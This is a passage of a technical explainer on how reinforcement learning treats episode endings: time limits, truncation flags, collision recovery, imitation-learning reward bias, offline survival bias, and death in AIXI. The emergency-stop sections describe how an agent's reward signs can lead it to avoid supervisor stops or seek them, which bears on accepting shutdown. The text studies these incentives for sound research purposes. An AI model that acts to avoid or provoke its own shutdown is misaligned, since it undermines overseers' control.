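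Pardo and colleagues trained agents on Hopper and Walker2D in episodes of 300 steps and tested them for up to a million. PPO with bootstrapping at the time limit clearly outperformed standard PPO, including a version trained with the usual 1,000-step limit. A Hopper trained on episodes of only 200 steps (1.6 seconds of simulated time) learned to hop for at least a million steps (more than two hours). Pardo and colleagues also built a task in which a ball pushes a cube to one target after another. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough for one target. In tests of 1,000 steps, the agent that bootstrapped reached far more targets than standard PPO.

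A time limit can also harm learning from a replay buffer, the store of the agent's past experience. Pardo and colleagues repeated an earlier maze experiment, with a reward of −1 per step and a limit of 200 steps, in which performance fell sharply as the buffer grew. When the learner bootstrapped at the limit, the buffer's size had almost no effect. The negative rewards explain part of the harm, since without bootstrapping a square where time ran out gets the same target, −1, as a square next to the goal.

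In one set of simulations, Kobayashi counted time limits as endings like any other. The tasks came from the DeepMind Control Suite, where episodes normally end only at the time limit. With an algorithm based on soft actor-critic, which rewards the agent for keeping its actions varied, a simulated cheetah scored 432.7 on average when the program set the value after the end to zero and 709.2 when it bootstrapped there. With an algorithm based on PPO, the scores were 597.3 and 568.7, a difference within the variation between runs, so treating a time limit as a true ending doesn't always harm performance.

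Reda and colleagues call this method the "infinite bootstrap" trick and include it among the eight design choices they examine for simulated locomotion. It should help most with bodies that rarely fail before the time limit. Two of their test bodies, the four-legged Ant and the HalfCheetah, are good candidates because they stay stable even after falling to the ground.

### Two flags instead of one

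For years, the most widely used reinforcement learning software, OpenAI Gym, made this error easy by returning a single "done" flag, which could mean that the walker had fallen or that its time had run out. Its successor, Gymnasium, returns two flags, "terminated" and "truncated". A training program should reset the environment when either is true, but should remove γV(s′) from the target only when "terminated" is true. A programmer who combines the two flags before computing the target makes the same error.

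Towers and colleagues illustrate the choice with a race over a fixed number of laps. If the end of the last lap is a termination, the agent can cross the line at a speed that would cause a crash, because the episode ends before the crash happens. If it is a truncation, the agent drives as though the race will continue, so it finishes more slowly but stays in control.

Bootstrapping through a real ending is also an error, because the network has no reliable estimate for a fallen body. On Kobayashi's double pendulum with its original rewards, ignoring the falls cut the PPO-based algorithm's score from 5,500.9 to 1,030.8, but slightly raised the score of the algorithm based on soft actor-critic, from 8,662.3 to 9,357.1.

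Towers and colleagues count only time-based cut-offs as truncation, whereas Pardo and colleagues recommend bootstrapping after any ending that doesn't come from the environment itself. These positions conflict when a person stops a robot, because the stop usually depends on the robot's state but the task could have continued.

### Emergency stops

*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) uses emergency stops to improve a policy that already performs a task moderately well. The agent receives −1 when a supervisor stops it and 0 otherwise, along with a penalty for departing from the original policy. Avoiding stops isn't enough, because an agent can often do so without performing the task. In a test without any explicit reward for avoiding stops, an agent learned to avoid them from the termination flag alone.

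Much of the work uses Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to land on a pad. The supervisor is a second program that can already land. It stops the agent when the chosen action is worse than the best available one by more than a set threshold. The original policies come from imitating the expert's landings. Training lasts 2.5 million steps, and only the value estimates change during the first 200,000. A landing counts as successful if it scores at least 200 points, and the agent is tested without the supervisor.

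The experiment on the termination flag set the reward for being stopped to zero, so the reward gave the agent no reason to avoid stops, and the correct result was to keep the original policy. But the code marked each stop as a termination. As training went on, the supervisor had to intervene less often, but the agent drifted away from the original policy and its success rate collapsed.

Pronovost and colleagues explain that a stopped agent loses all the reward it could have collected later, and that this loss outweighs the other terms. This holds only if the later terms are positive on balance. The learner still received a bonus for varied actions and a term for staying close to the original policy, so giving stops zero reward didn't make every reward zero. If those terms had been negative on balance, the same termination flag would have encouraged the agent to get itself stopped. Their sign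 therefore matters to any designer who wants an agent to accept shutdown.

Terminating the episode at each stop also violates the method's assumption that the rules for moving from one state to the next stay the same. The authors therefore mark stops as truncations. If e is 1 on a stop and 0 otherwise, the target at a stop changes from −e to −e + γV(s′). The penalty for a stop is then exactly the 1 that the designers chose, and the policy's other aims keep their intended weight.

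Avoiding stops can be a poor substitute for learning the task. In a separate comparison, an earlier method that learns only to avoid stops landed successfully 62% of the time, compared with 99% for the method that also stays close to the original policy. When the supervisor reacted 32 steps late, the earlier method succeeded 1% of the time and the other method 99%. In another test, where the supervisor intervened only when the craft descended too fast near the ground, the earlier method avoided stops by staying away from the ground.

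Treating a stop as truncation corrects the target but can't recover the steps that would have followed. Pronovost and colleagues tested this by adding random mistakes to the supervisor. When the supervisor missed 99% of the steps on which it should have intervened, their method still succeeded 95% of the time. When false stops interrupted about 99% of otherwise successful episodes, its success rate fell to 61%. They didn't test human supervisors, whose mistakes might be less regular.

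### When a stop really is the end

A stop can also be a real loss. A passenger who gets out of a self-driving car ends the ride, and the driver can't earn anything more from it. Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, model this case. Each action has a hidden cost to a human observer, and the costs add up. If C is the total so far and b is the observer's tolerance, the probability of a stop at the next step is

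1/(1 + e^{b − C}).

With b = 4, an observer has a 1.8% chance of ending the ride at each step before any costs arise. The chance rises to about 12% after costs of 2 and to 50% after costs of 4. The expected remaining ride, assuming no further costs, falls from about 56 steps to 8 and then to 2. A stop leads to an absorbing state with zero reward.

The agent sees only whether the observer has stopped it. Tennenholtz and colleagues train networks to estimate the hidden costs from this signal. Every step without a stop is also evidence that the recent actions were acceptable. The program gives the policy the estimated total cost and uses the estimated probability of survival as a discount factor. An agent that has annoyed its passenger therefore gives less weight to later rewards, which it may never receive.

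The paper tests the method on a driving game in which the agent earns rewards for overtaking. In one version, the simulated passenger disliked the car collecting coins, and the agent could learn this only from being stopped. The method scored 8.7 on average, compared with 5.9 for the best standard method, which received a fixed penalty for each stop. The paper describes this as a doubling, but these averages give a gain of about 47%.

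For another version, five people watched recorded driving and stopped it when they felt continual discomfort. The researchers used the resulting 512 stops to train a model that imitated human passengers. Under that model, the method scored 8.3, compared with 7.4 for the fixed penalty and 4.9 for an agent that ignored stops. The difference between 8.3 and 7.4 is small compared with the variation across five runs. Without the survival-based discount, the method's score fell to 5.9. A variant that also subtracted the estimated costs from the reward scored highest, at 11.8.

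Tennenholtz and colleagues argue that avoiding stops is compatible with collecting reward, because an agent that lasts longer can collect more. Their argument depends on the model's rewards lying between 0 and 1, since negative rewards would again give the agent a reason to get stopped.

The two papers recommend opposite flags because they study different situations. Pronovost and colleagues use stops as training feedback and then remove the supervisor, so the agent shouldn't learn that a stop ends all future reward. Tennenholtz and colleagues expect the observer to remain after training, so a stop will still have the same consequence as in the model.

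### Collisions that a car can recover from

Some interruptions delay the agent but are not final. Honda, Kada and Hosogaya (2026) train a one-tenth-scale racing car that drives on its own for hours in *ReBound*. After a collision, a second controller reverses the car away from the wall and returns control to the learning agent. Programs for such cars commonly treat the collision as a termination, even though driving resumes a few seconds later.

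Honda and colleagues call the resulting loss a hidden collision penalty. Let G be the return from the moment the car starts driving again, and suppose the recovery takes n steps with zero reward. A termination removes the whole of γG from the value of the action that caused the collision. The actual loss from the delay is only

(1 − γⁿ) × γG.

On their smallest simulated track, recovery took 38 steps on average, γ was 0.99, and the return from ordinary driving was about 26. Termination reduces that return by about 25.7, while the actual delay reduces it by about 8.2. The difference of 17.6 is nearly six times the designers' penalty of 3 for a collision at top speed. Faster recovery makes the error larger, because more of the return remains after a shorter delay.

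Their method, ReBound, treats the collision and the recovery as one long step. It bootstraps from the state in which the car resumes driving and multiplies that value by γ once for each step elapsed. They compared it with termination and a time-out treatment, which bootstraps from the same state but discounts the recovery as a single step. Each test ended after 500 steps or at the first collision.

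| Simulated track | Treatment of a collision | Average return | Tests that ended in a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| LabTrack | Termination | 52.9 | 70% |
| LabTrack | Time-out | 11.1 | 100% |
| LabTrack | ReBound | 139.7 | 3% |
| Moscow Raceway | Termination | 136.3 | 87% |
| Moscow Raceway | Time-out | 84.5 | 100% |
| Moscow Raceway | ReBound | 234.8 | 30% |
| Oschersleben | Termination | 161.9 | 73% |
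| Oschersleben | Time-out | 52.7 | 100% |
| Oschersleben | ReBound | 220.7 | 33% |

The time-out agents drove recklessly, since they lost little in a collision beyond the stated penalty. More surprisingly, the agents with the large hidden penalty also collided far more often than ReBound's. Honda and colleagues found that the value network couldn't reproduce the sudden drop in value just before a collision and smoothed it out. The shallower drop in ReBound's targets was easier to learn, so its estimates were more accurate close to the walls.

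ReBound's results depend on both the new target and subtracting the average reward from every step. The subtraction includes the recovery steps so that, as in a continuing task, it doesn't change which policy is best. Without it, the new target scored lower than termination on all three tracks. With the subtraction and the termination target, the car drove at only 0.59 metres per second on LabTrack.

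On a real track, ReBound averaged a return of 68.3 when the car could recover and continue, compared with 3.9 for termination. Honda and colleagues trained each method only once on that track, and ReBound's return varied widely between test runs. With soft actor-critic instead of their usual algorithm, ReBound raised the return on two simulated tracks but lowered it from 256.5 to 186.8 on the third. The method also assumes that the car can always recover, but a collision that destroyed the car would be a real termination.

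### Lowering the value after every ending

Kobayashi's remedy for overvalued failures doesn't require the designer to classify each ending. On a terminating step, the program uses the target

r + γV(s′) − U,

where U is never negative. The size of U depends on two gaps. One is the difference between the estimates for the last two states. The other is the difference between the estimate for the current state and r/(1 − γ), the value of receiving the present reward forever. With γ = 0.99 and Kobayashi's settings, U is about an eighth of the sum of the two gaps.

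A walker that reaches the time limit in a steady gait has almost the same value before and after the last step, and both values are close to r/(1 − γ). U is then nearly zero, and the program bootstraps as Pardo and colleagues recommend. The gaps are usually larger when an agent with negative rewards fails. Suppose the last reward is −1 and the estimates for the last two states are both −60. The second gap is 40, so U is about 4.9 and the target is about −65. The usual method would give a target of −1, which makes failing look better than continuing.

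The formula still relies on the network's uncorrected estimate for the final state, and its results are mixed. On a task that rewards an agent only for balancing a pole, the method scored 724.9 with the PPO-based algorithm, compared with 496.1 when the value after the end was set to zero. With the algorithm based on soft actor-critic, it scored 66.4, compared with 134.7 for simple bootstrapping. The results varied so much between runs that this second difference may be due to chance. Kobayashi suggests that the method made the soft actor-critic agent explore too much, and that designers may do better to leave time limits out of the method.

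## Survival and early ending under learned, wrong or missing rewards

A designer can check the sign of a hand-written reward, but in imitation learning the reward comes from a second program that is still learning. The reward for a typical step may be negative early in training and positive later. The reward after termination remains zero, so the agent's incentive to continue or end the episode can change without any decision by the designer.

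### How a classifier becomes a reward

Adversarial imitation learning starts from recordings of an expert's states and actions, without rewards. A neural network called the discriminator is trained to distinguish the expert's individual steps from the agent's. Its output D is the estimated probability that a step came from the expert. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains the agent on a reward that rises with D, and training alternates between the agent and the discriminator. If the agent behaves exactly like the expert, the discriminator cannot tell their steps apart, and D is 0.5 everywhere.

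The best-known method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), commonly uses one of two reward formulas. A later method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), uses their sum.

| D | −log(1 − D) | log D | log D − log(1 − D) (AIRL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | −2.30 | −2.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.30 | −0.11 | 2.20 |

All three formulas give more reward for steps that look more like the expert's. But −log(1 − D) is always positive, so it includes an alive bonus, while log D is always negative, so it includes a step penalty.

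Suppose a simulated walker already imitates its expert perfectly, so the discriminator outputs D = 0.5, and γ is 0.99. With the reward −log(1 − D), walking forever gives a discounted return of 69.3. With log D, it gives −69.3, so the walker would do better to fall and end the episode, which gives a single reward of −4.6 if the discriminator rates the fall at D = 0.01.

With the AIRL formula, a perfect imitator receives zero reward on every step, the same as after termination. Early in training, the discriminator easily distinguishes the agent's steps from the expert's, so D is low and nearly all the agent's rewards are negative. Kostrikov and colleagues report that agents at this stage commonly end the episode early instead of trying to imitate the expert.

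### Why looping can beat the expert

Kostrikov and colleagues use a three-state example to show how a positive reward can spoil a task with a goal. The expert moves from the first state to the second and then to the goal, where the episode ends. Another agent moves to the second state, steps back to the first and returns to the second before going to the goal.

A fully trained discriminator compares how often each step occurs in the two sets of records. The move from the first state to the second makes up half of the expert's steps and half of the other agent's, so D = 0.5. The move to the goal makes up half of the expert's steps and a quarter of the other agent's, so D = 2/3. The expert never steps back, so D = 0 there. With −log(1 − D), the three rewards are 0.693, 1.099 and 0. (Kostrikov and colleagues print 0.3 and 0.477 for the first two, which are base-10 logarithms. Changing the base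 multiplies every reward by the same positive number, so their conclusion stands.)

With γ = 0.99, the expert's return is

0.693 + 0.99 × 1.099 ≈ 1.78,

and the return with one detour is

0.693 + 0 + 0.99² × 0.693 + 0.99³ × 1.099 ≈ 2.44.

The detour earns the 0.693 reward a second time and only delays the reward for reaching the goal, so it is the better choice whenever γ is above about 0.73. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* derives a similar threshold for an idealised discriminator that gives the same positive reward for every expert action and zero for every other action. Looping forever then beats finishing if γ is at least 0.618, and designers rarely choose a lower discount factor.

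The discriminator keeps learning, which could in principle lead the agent to stop looping. If the agent never goes to the goal, only the expert's records contain that step, so D rises towards 1 and the reward, −log(1 − D), grows without limit. But looping forever is worth about 34.5 from the second state, so D would have to come within about 10⁻¹⁵ of 1 for the goal to be worth more. Programs usually cap the reward well before that to keep training stable.

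### What an untrained discriminator can teach

Kostrikov and colleagues also ran GAIL with the discriminator fixed at 0.5 for every step. The reward −log(1 − D) was then a constant 0.69, and the agent had no information about the expert. On Hopper it nevertheless reached a return of around 1,000, about a third of the expert's. It did better than behavioural cloning, which trains a network to copy the expert's actions directly. (To make imitation harder, the experiments kept only every twentieth step of the expert's recordings.)

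A Hopper that stands still for a full episode also scores 1,000, so the agent may have learned only to stay upright. A researcher who saw the score without knowing about the fixed discriminator might have concluded that the agent had partly learned to imitate.

A constant negative reward can be just as misleading on a task with a goal. *Addressing reward bias* tested agents in small grid worlds, using log D as the reward with the discriminator fixed at 0.5. In the simplest world, an empty room where the episode ended only at the goal, the agent succeeded in every test. In a world with four doors, opening any door ended the episode, but only the red one counted as success. The success rate there is 25% in the paper's text, which is what an agent would achieve by opening the nearest door, but 38% in its results table.

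### A learned reward for the absorbing state

Kostrikov and colleagues' remedy is to have the discriminator score the ending too. They add one more number to the description of each state, which is 0 on ordinary steps. When an episode terminates, they add an absorbing state to the record, with this number set to 1 and all the others set to 0. They do this for both the expert's and the agent's records, so the discriminator can learn how typical it is for the expert to have finished. The absorbing state's reward comes from the same formula as every other reward, and the return includes it at every step after termination, indefinitely.

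In the three-state example, suppose absorbing steps fill every episode up to 100 steps. The expert spends 98 steps in the absorbing state and the agent with the detour spends 96, so D for that state is 98/194 and the reward, −log(1 − D), is 0.70. The move from the first state to the second occurs once in the expert's 100 steps and twice in the other agent's, so its reward falls to 0.41. The reward for reaching the goal is 0.69. After four steps both agents are in the absorbing state, so only the rewards of the first four steps differ. The expert collects 2.46 and the agent with the detour 1.48. The formula still gives a positive reward at every step, but ending the episode no longer stops the rewards.

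A walker has the opposite incentive, to avoid falling. If the expert never falls, only the agent's records contain absorbing steps, so D is low on those steps. With the AIRL formula and D = 0.1, the agent would receive −2.2 per step forever after a fall, a discounted total of about −220.

Kostrikov and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks in which a robot arm had to reach one of three blocks as quickly as possible, or push one block next to another. A person wearing a virtual-reality headset demonstrated the tasks by moving the gripper with a hand controller. With −log(1 − D) and no learned reward for the absorbing state, the agent failed completely even with 600 demonstrations. With the full method, the agent quickly learned to imitate the person, but this method changes both the reward formula, to AIRL's, and the treatment of the ending. In a separate test, they kept the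 AIRL formula and varied only the treatment of the ending. They conclude that an agent needs the learned reward for the absorbing state even with that formula, because the negative rewards otherwise make it stop early.

### Endings that look the same

The absorbing state has the same description whether the episode ended at the goal or in failure, so the discriminator can't distinguish the two endings, according to *Addressing reward bias*. In the three-state example, almost all of the expert's return comes from the absorbing state. If failure leads to the same state, an agent can collect nearly all of that return by failing.

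The discriminator can still give a low reward to the step that opens the wrong door, but the agent receives that reward only once, while it keeps receiving the reward for having finished. An optimal agent would still choose the red door if it were only a few steps further away, since the later rewards are the same for both doors. During training, though, opening any door is such an improvement that the agent may never learn which one to open.

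The paper compares reward formulas on five grid worlds. In Empty and DoorKey, the episode can end only at the goal. GoToDoor has four doors. In RedBlueDoors, the agent has to open a red door before a blue one, but opening the blue door ends the episode even if the red door is still closed. In DistShift, touching lava ends the episode. The table gives success rates over 60 test episodes, 20 for each of three random seeds.

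| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| log D | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Learned absorbing-state reward | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

With the learned absorbing-state reward, the agent found the red door about as often as it would have by opening doors at random, which fits the objection. But it also did worse in DoorKey, where every ending is a success, so part of the problem was probably slow learning. The paper's version of Kostrikov and colleagues' method learned only from recent experience, whereas the original reuses older experience.

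The AIRL formula did best in all five worlds. The paper supports this with an argument about another idealised discriminator, which gives a reward of R for an expert action and −R for any other. Going round in a loop then earns no net reward, so finishing is always better. The argument assumes that the agent can earn positive rewards by acting like the expert. An untrained agent can't do this, at least at first, if the discriminator classes all its actions as non-expert.

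### Tasks that hide the bias

The AIRL formula does much worse on walking robots. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (Wang, 2021) tested eight reward formulas on six simulated control tasks, with five expert recordings for each task. The table shows the results for four of them, using GAIL with PPO. A score of 1 matches the expert.

| Reward | Ant | BipedalWalker | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Reacher | Walker2d |
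|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.10 | 1.01 | 0.91 | 1.07 |
| log D | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.10 | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0.00 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 0.01 | 0.32 | 1.11 | 0.00 | 0.91 | 0.00 |
| e^D | −0.01 | 0.70 | 1.11 | 0.56 | 0.91 | 0.24 |

On HalfCheetah, where every episode runs to the time limit, the sign of the reward makes no difference. On Ant, Hopper and Walker2d, an episode ends early when the body gets into a bad state, and reward formulas that allow negative values fail completely.

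Kostrikov and colleagues had already noted that −log(1 − D) works well where the task calls for a survival bonus. Wang presents the formula's success as contradicting them, and suggests that the bias towards survival may be less common than researchers had imagined. But most of Wang's tasks give the agent little or no reason to finish early, so they could hardly have revealed a bias against finishing. In the grid worlds, where the agent does have reason to finish early, the formula almost never succeeded.

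The last row of the table resembles the experiments with too large an alive bonus. The reward e^D lies between 1 and 2.72, so even the least expert-like step earns 1. Wang suspects that this reward for poor steps harms learning early in training.

The learning algorithm also matters. On BipedalWalker, the AIRL formula succeeded with TD3 but performed poorly with PPO, while log D failed with both.

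### A direct test for the bias

*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) introduces small diagnostic tasks for programs that learn from human data. Two of them test only whether a program is biased towards long or short episodes. The agent can move back and forth between two states until a limit of ten steps, or leave the second state for a terminal one. Every step earns +1 in EarlyTerm+ and −1 in EarlyTerm−. The best policy is to stay for all ten steps in EarlyTerm+ and to end the episode in two steps in EarlyTerm−.

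Freire and colleagues scored programs on a scale where 0 is the return of random actions and 1 is the expert's. Episodes with random actions last 3.9 steps on average, so an agent that never leaves scores about −3.3 in EarlyTerm−. They tested three published implementations of GAIL with 15 random seeds each. Two matched the expert in EarlyTerm+ but did worse than random in EarlyTerm−. The third succeeded in EarlyTerm− but did worse than random in EarlyTerm+. Someone who had tested only one of them on Hopper could have drawn the wrong conclusion about GAIL.

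The tests also exposed a problem in a program that learns a reward from preferences between pairs of short segments of behaviour. All the segments have the same length. If they last ten steps, adding a constant c to every reward raises both totals by 10c and leaves the difference between them unchanged. This offset therefore cannot be inferred from the comparisons, yet it determines whether an agent should end its episodes.

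In the two EarlyTerm tasks, every segment earns the same amount, so comparing segments gave no information and the learned reward kept its random initial values. Depending on the seed, some runs matched the expert and others did no better than random actions. Comparing whole episodes of different lengths would reveal the reward's sign, because a person who prefers the longer of two otherwise similar episodes must value each additional step.

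### Survival with the wrong reward

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed dataset and can't try actions out. A network may greatly overestimate the value of an action that never appears in the data, and the agent has no way to discover the error. Many offline algorithms are therefore pessimistic, meaning they assign low values to actions and states outside the data.

In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Li, Misra and colleagues trained offline agents after replacing the recorded rewards with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards multiplied by −1. Many of the agents still learned to keep a simulated body upright. The table gives the average episode length, out of 1,000 steps, for two algorithms, ATAC and CQL. The "medium" records come from a partly trained agent and the "random" ones from random actions.

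| Records | Algorithm | Length in the records | True rewards | Zero rewards | Random rewards | Negated rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | ATAC | 457 | 808 | 1,000 | 999 | 998 |
| Hopper, medium | CQL | 457 | 851 | 595 | 447 | 962 |
| Hopper, random | ATAC | 22 | 79 | 714 | 553 | 959 |
| Walker2d, medium | ATAC | 840 | 977 | 1,000 | 998 | 1,000 |
| Walker2d, medium | CQL | 840 | 991 | 105 | 87 | 322 |

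A Hopper agent trained with ATAC on negated rewards stayed upright. These rewards are mostly negative while it is upright, so by the usual reasoning it should have fallen as soon as possible.

Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm behaves as if it were maximising the given reward but had to stay within the data. They call this the survival instinct. In effect, the algorithm subtracts a large penalty λ from the reward for every step that the data don't cover.

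For example, suppose every reward in the data is −1 and γ is 0.99. Staying within the data forever is then worth −100. ATAC's settings allow value estimates as low as −200. If ATAC assigns that value to any action that leads outside the data, even endless penalties are better than leaving. Leaving the data then acts like entering a terminal state, but with a very low value instead of zero.

This works only because Li and colleagues removed the steps on which the body fell from the records. A recorded fall is part of the data, and the termination flag leads from there to an absorbing state, so an agent with negative rewards could end its losses by falling and still stay within the data. (They also had a practical reason to remove these steps, because the records contained no valid next state for them.)

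Removing the falls from the records accounts for part of the improvement in the table. On the random Hopper records, ATAC with the true rewards lasted 79 steps with the falls included and 567 without them. Some other algorithms did worse without the falls. On one set of Walker2d records, CQL's average dropped from 998 steps to 13.

### Conditions for the offline survival instinct

Staying within the data helps only if the data mostly contain good behaviour. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a grid world in which the agent has to reach a key and avoid lava. In the data, an episode stops as soon as the agent touches lava, so failed episodes are short, while an agent at the key can stay there forever. Their algorithm starts with pessimistic values and subtracts a penalty proportional to 1/√n for an action that occurs n times in the data. Because the data don't show what happens after a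 short episode stops, the agent learns to follow the long ones, which end at the key. It reached the key with each of three wrong rewards, while an agent that copied the recorded actions did not.

This pattern is called length bias. The Hopper and Walker2d datasets have it because a robot that performs badly falls early, which makes its episodes short. Data from an optimal expert helps for a different reason, since an agent that stays within that data has to act like the expert.

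HalfCheetah episodes don't end when the agent falls, and all the records last 1,000 steps. On the medium records, CQL scored 57.2 with the true rewards and between 42.7 and 43.5 with the wrong ones, on a scale where 100 is the expert's score. On records that also included expert behaviour, it scored 81.2 with zero rewards, 75.2 with the true ones and only 42.4 with negated ones. Those records contained both good and mediocre running, so the agent could stay within them while the negated rewards steered it towards the mediocre running.

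More varied data can make an agent more dependent on the right reward. When the data came from many stages of training, agents trained with wrong rewards generally performed worse on Hopper and Walker2d than agents trained with the true ones, because the data contained several ways to stay upright without running well.

Tasks with a goal need a different kind of record. For 15 robot-arm tasks, Li and colleagues marked reaching the goal as a termination and cut off failed attempts after 500 steps without marking them as terminated. The program then treats a success as lasting forever, while the records don't show what follows a failure. ATAC generally succeeded at least as often as an agent that copied the recorded actions, even though the random and negated rewards gave long failures a higher recorded return than quick successes. Without the termination mark, all records would have lasted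 500 steps and the advantage would have disappeared.

Li and colleagues still used the true reward to choose how pessimistic the algorithm should be. For each set of records and each kind of reward, they tried up to four settings and kept the one that performed best on the actual task. A designer without the true reward would have to choose this setting some other way.

The survival instinct can also serve as a safety measure. On 16 simulated navigation tasks with hazards, Li and colleagues deleted from the data every step on which the agent had incurred a safety cost, then ran ATAC on the rest without any special treatment of safety. ATAC kept within the cost limit on nine tasks, compared with seven for the best specialised method on each task. It failed badly on the four tasks that involve driving in circles, where the specialised methods also struggled. But because the agent stays within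 its data, Li and colleagues warn that even the right reward may not correct unwanted behaviour that the data favour.

### Curiosity and death

An agent can also learn without any reward for the task. Curiosity-driven agents receive a reward for events that a learned model failed to predict, so they seek out situations they can't yet predict. These rewards are never negative, so with the value after termination set to zero, as is usual, they would encourage the agent to stay alive whatever else it learned.

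*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) notes that the end of an episode can reveal information about the task. In some Atari games, an agent that receives +1 for every step alive and 0 on death already gets a high score. In Breakout, for example, keeping the ball in play for longer also breaks more bricks. The study therefore removed the termination signal, so the agents always bootstrapped from the next state and treated death as an ordinary transition, "to be avoided only if it is boring".

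When the reward is the model's prediction error, dying usually lowers it, because the game returns to an opening that the agent has seen many times and the model predicts well. Suppose an agent receives 1 per step in a new part of the game, and after a death receives 0.1 per step for the 100 steps it needs to get back. With γ = 0.99, staying alive is worth 100 and starting again is worth about 43, so the agent loses about 57 by dying. With a termination signal at death, it would lose all 100.

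The incentive reverses if the agent is stuck where it has little left to learn. If it expects a reward of only 0.02 per step there, its value is 2, so it gains about 41 by dying and starting again. Whether a curious agent without a termination signal prefers to survive therefore depends on how much it can still learn where it is compared with after a restart, and this changes as its model improves.

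The agents in the study trained without the game's reward or the termination signal, but they still collected game rewards in eight Atari games and in Super Mario Bros. Removing the termination signal made it possible to attribute these rewards to curiosity, because an agent trained with the signal might have scored well only by staying alive.

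## Death in the theory of AIXI

AIXI, the idealised agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, was defined without a termination signal, unlike the curious agents, whose designers had removed it. AIXI accounts for possible endings through probabilities that add up to less than 1. Because of that shortfall, adding a constant to every reward can change its choices.

### A mixture of all computable environments

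AIXI is a mathematically defined agent that no computer can run exactly. At the start, it knows only that some program could simulate its environment. At each step, it takes an action and receives a percept. An environment is any rule that gives the probability of each possible next percept, given the full history of actions and percepts. Because the rule can use the full history, the theory doesn't need states.

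AIXI doesn't know which environment it is in, so it averages over all the candidates:

ξ = ∑ w_ν ν.

Here ν is a candidate environment, w_ν is its weight and ξ is the resulting mixture. The initial weight is 2^{−K(ν)}, where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes ν. An environment that needs 30 bits starts with 1/1,024 of the weight of one that needs 20. After each percept, AIXI updates the weights by Bayes' rule, multiplying each weight by the probability of that percept under its environment and then rescaling them all. The literature calls these weights the agent's beliefs.

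AIXI follows the policy with the highest expected return under ξ. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that this policy is optimal on average over all computable environments, weighted as in ξ, though another agent may earn more in a particular environment. AIXI needs no separate rule for exploration, because an action's expected return already includes what the agent could gain from the information the action provides.

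The theory also uses two related agents. AIμ is given the true environment, μ, and only has to find the best policy for it. AIξ learns as AIXI does, but its candidate environments can be any countable class, with any positive weights.

### Why some of the probability is missing

The obvious candidates are the computable environments whose probabilities add up to 1, called measures. There are only countably many of them, so a complete list exists, but no program can produce it. Sterkenburg (2026) explains why in *Solomonoff Induction*, using an argument that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam and concerns the simpler problem of predicting the next bit in a sequence of zeros and ones.

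No program can list all the computable measures. If one could, a weighted mixture of them would be computable, and it would learn to predict every sequence that a program can generate. But another program could then compute the mixture's probabilities for the next bit, output a bit with probability at most one half, and repeat this forever. The mixture would never give the next bit of that sequence a probability above one half, so it would never learn the sequence, even though a program generates it.

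A program can list all programs, including those that stop producing output, either because they halt or because they run forever without writing another symbol. No general method can identify these programs in advance, because it would solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will ever stop. Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, on which AIXI is based, therefore includes these programs.

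*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) illustrates the consequence with a machine that flips coins as it runs and writes symbols it can't erase. The probability that its output begins with 0 and the probability that it begins with 1 add up to 1 if the machine is certain to write something, and to less than 1 otherwise. A probability assignment whose total may be less than 1 in this way is a semimeasure, and the amount missing at a given step is the semimeasure loss.

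*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* gives a simple example. Suppose a sequence ends before its first bit with probability 1/2 and otherwise consists of random bits forever. The first bit is 0 with probability 1/4 and 1 with probability 1/4, so half the probability is missing. No more probability is lost after the first bit.

AIXI's candidates include interactive versions of such programs, so ξ is a semimeasure. A program can approximate ξ from below by running the candidates for longer and longer and adding up the probability of what they have written so far. But it can't determine in general whether a candidate that has written nothing for a long time will write another symbol, so it can't compute how much probability will be missing in the end.

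### Missing probability as a chance of death

Martin, Everitt and Hutter give this loss a meaning. After a history h and an action a, the loss of environment ν is

L_ν(h, a) = 1 − ∑ ν(e | h, a),

where the sum runs over all possible percepts e. Martin and colleagues take L_ν, the chance that no percept arrives, to be the probability that the agent dies at this step. Other readings are possible, but this one is general. Any pattern of death probabilities, however it depends on the history, corresponds to some semimeasure, and in fact to infinitely many. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* extends the reading to policies. A policy that is a semimeasure describes an agent that may fail to act and so cease to exist, and an environment that is a semimeasure describes a world that may end.

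To prove that this kind of death is equivalent to entering a death-state with zero reward, Martin and colleagues build a second environment, μ′, from the original one, μ. They add a death-percept with a reward of 0, give it exactly the probability missing in μ, and leave the probabilities of all other percepts unchanged. Once the death-percept has appeared, it appears at every later step with probability 1. The probabilities in μ′ therefore add up to 1.

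The value of a policy is the sum, over future steps and possible histories, of each discounted reward multiplied by the probability of the history that leads to it. Histories without the death-percept have the same probability in μ and μ′, so they contribute the same amount to both sums. Histories that contain it occur only in μ′, and every step after death adds nothing because its reward is zero. Each policy therefore has the same value in both environments, so the same policy is best in both.

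For example, suppose μ gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and no percept with probability 0.1, and γ is 0.9. The value satisfies V = 0.9 × (1 + 0.9V), so V is about 4.74. The equation for μ′ has an extra term, 0.1 × 0, which doesn't change V. The striding robot also had a 10% chance of falling, but its value was 5.26 because it received its reward even on the step that ended in a fall. In the semimeasure model the reward is part of the percept, so the agent gets no reward on the step when it dies.

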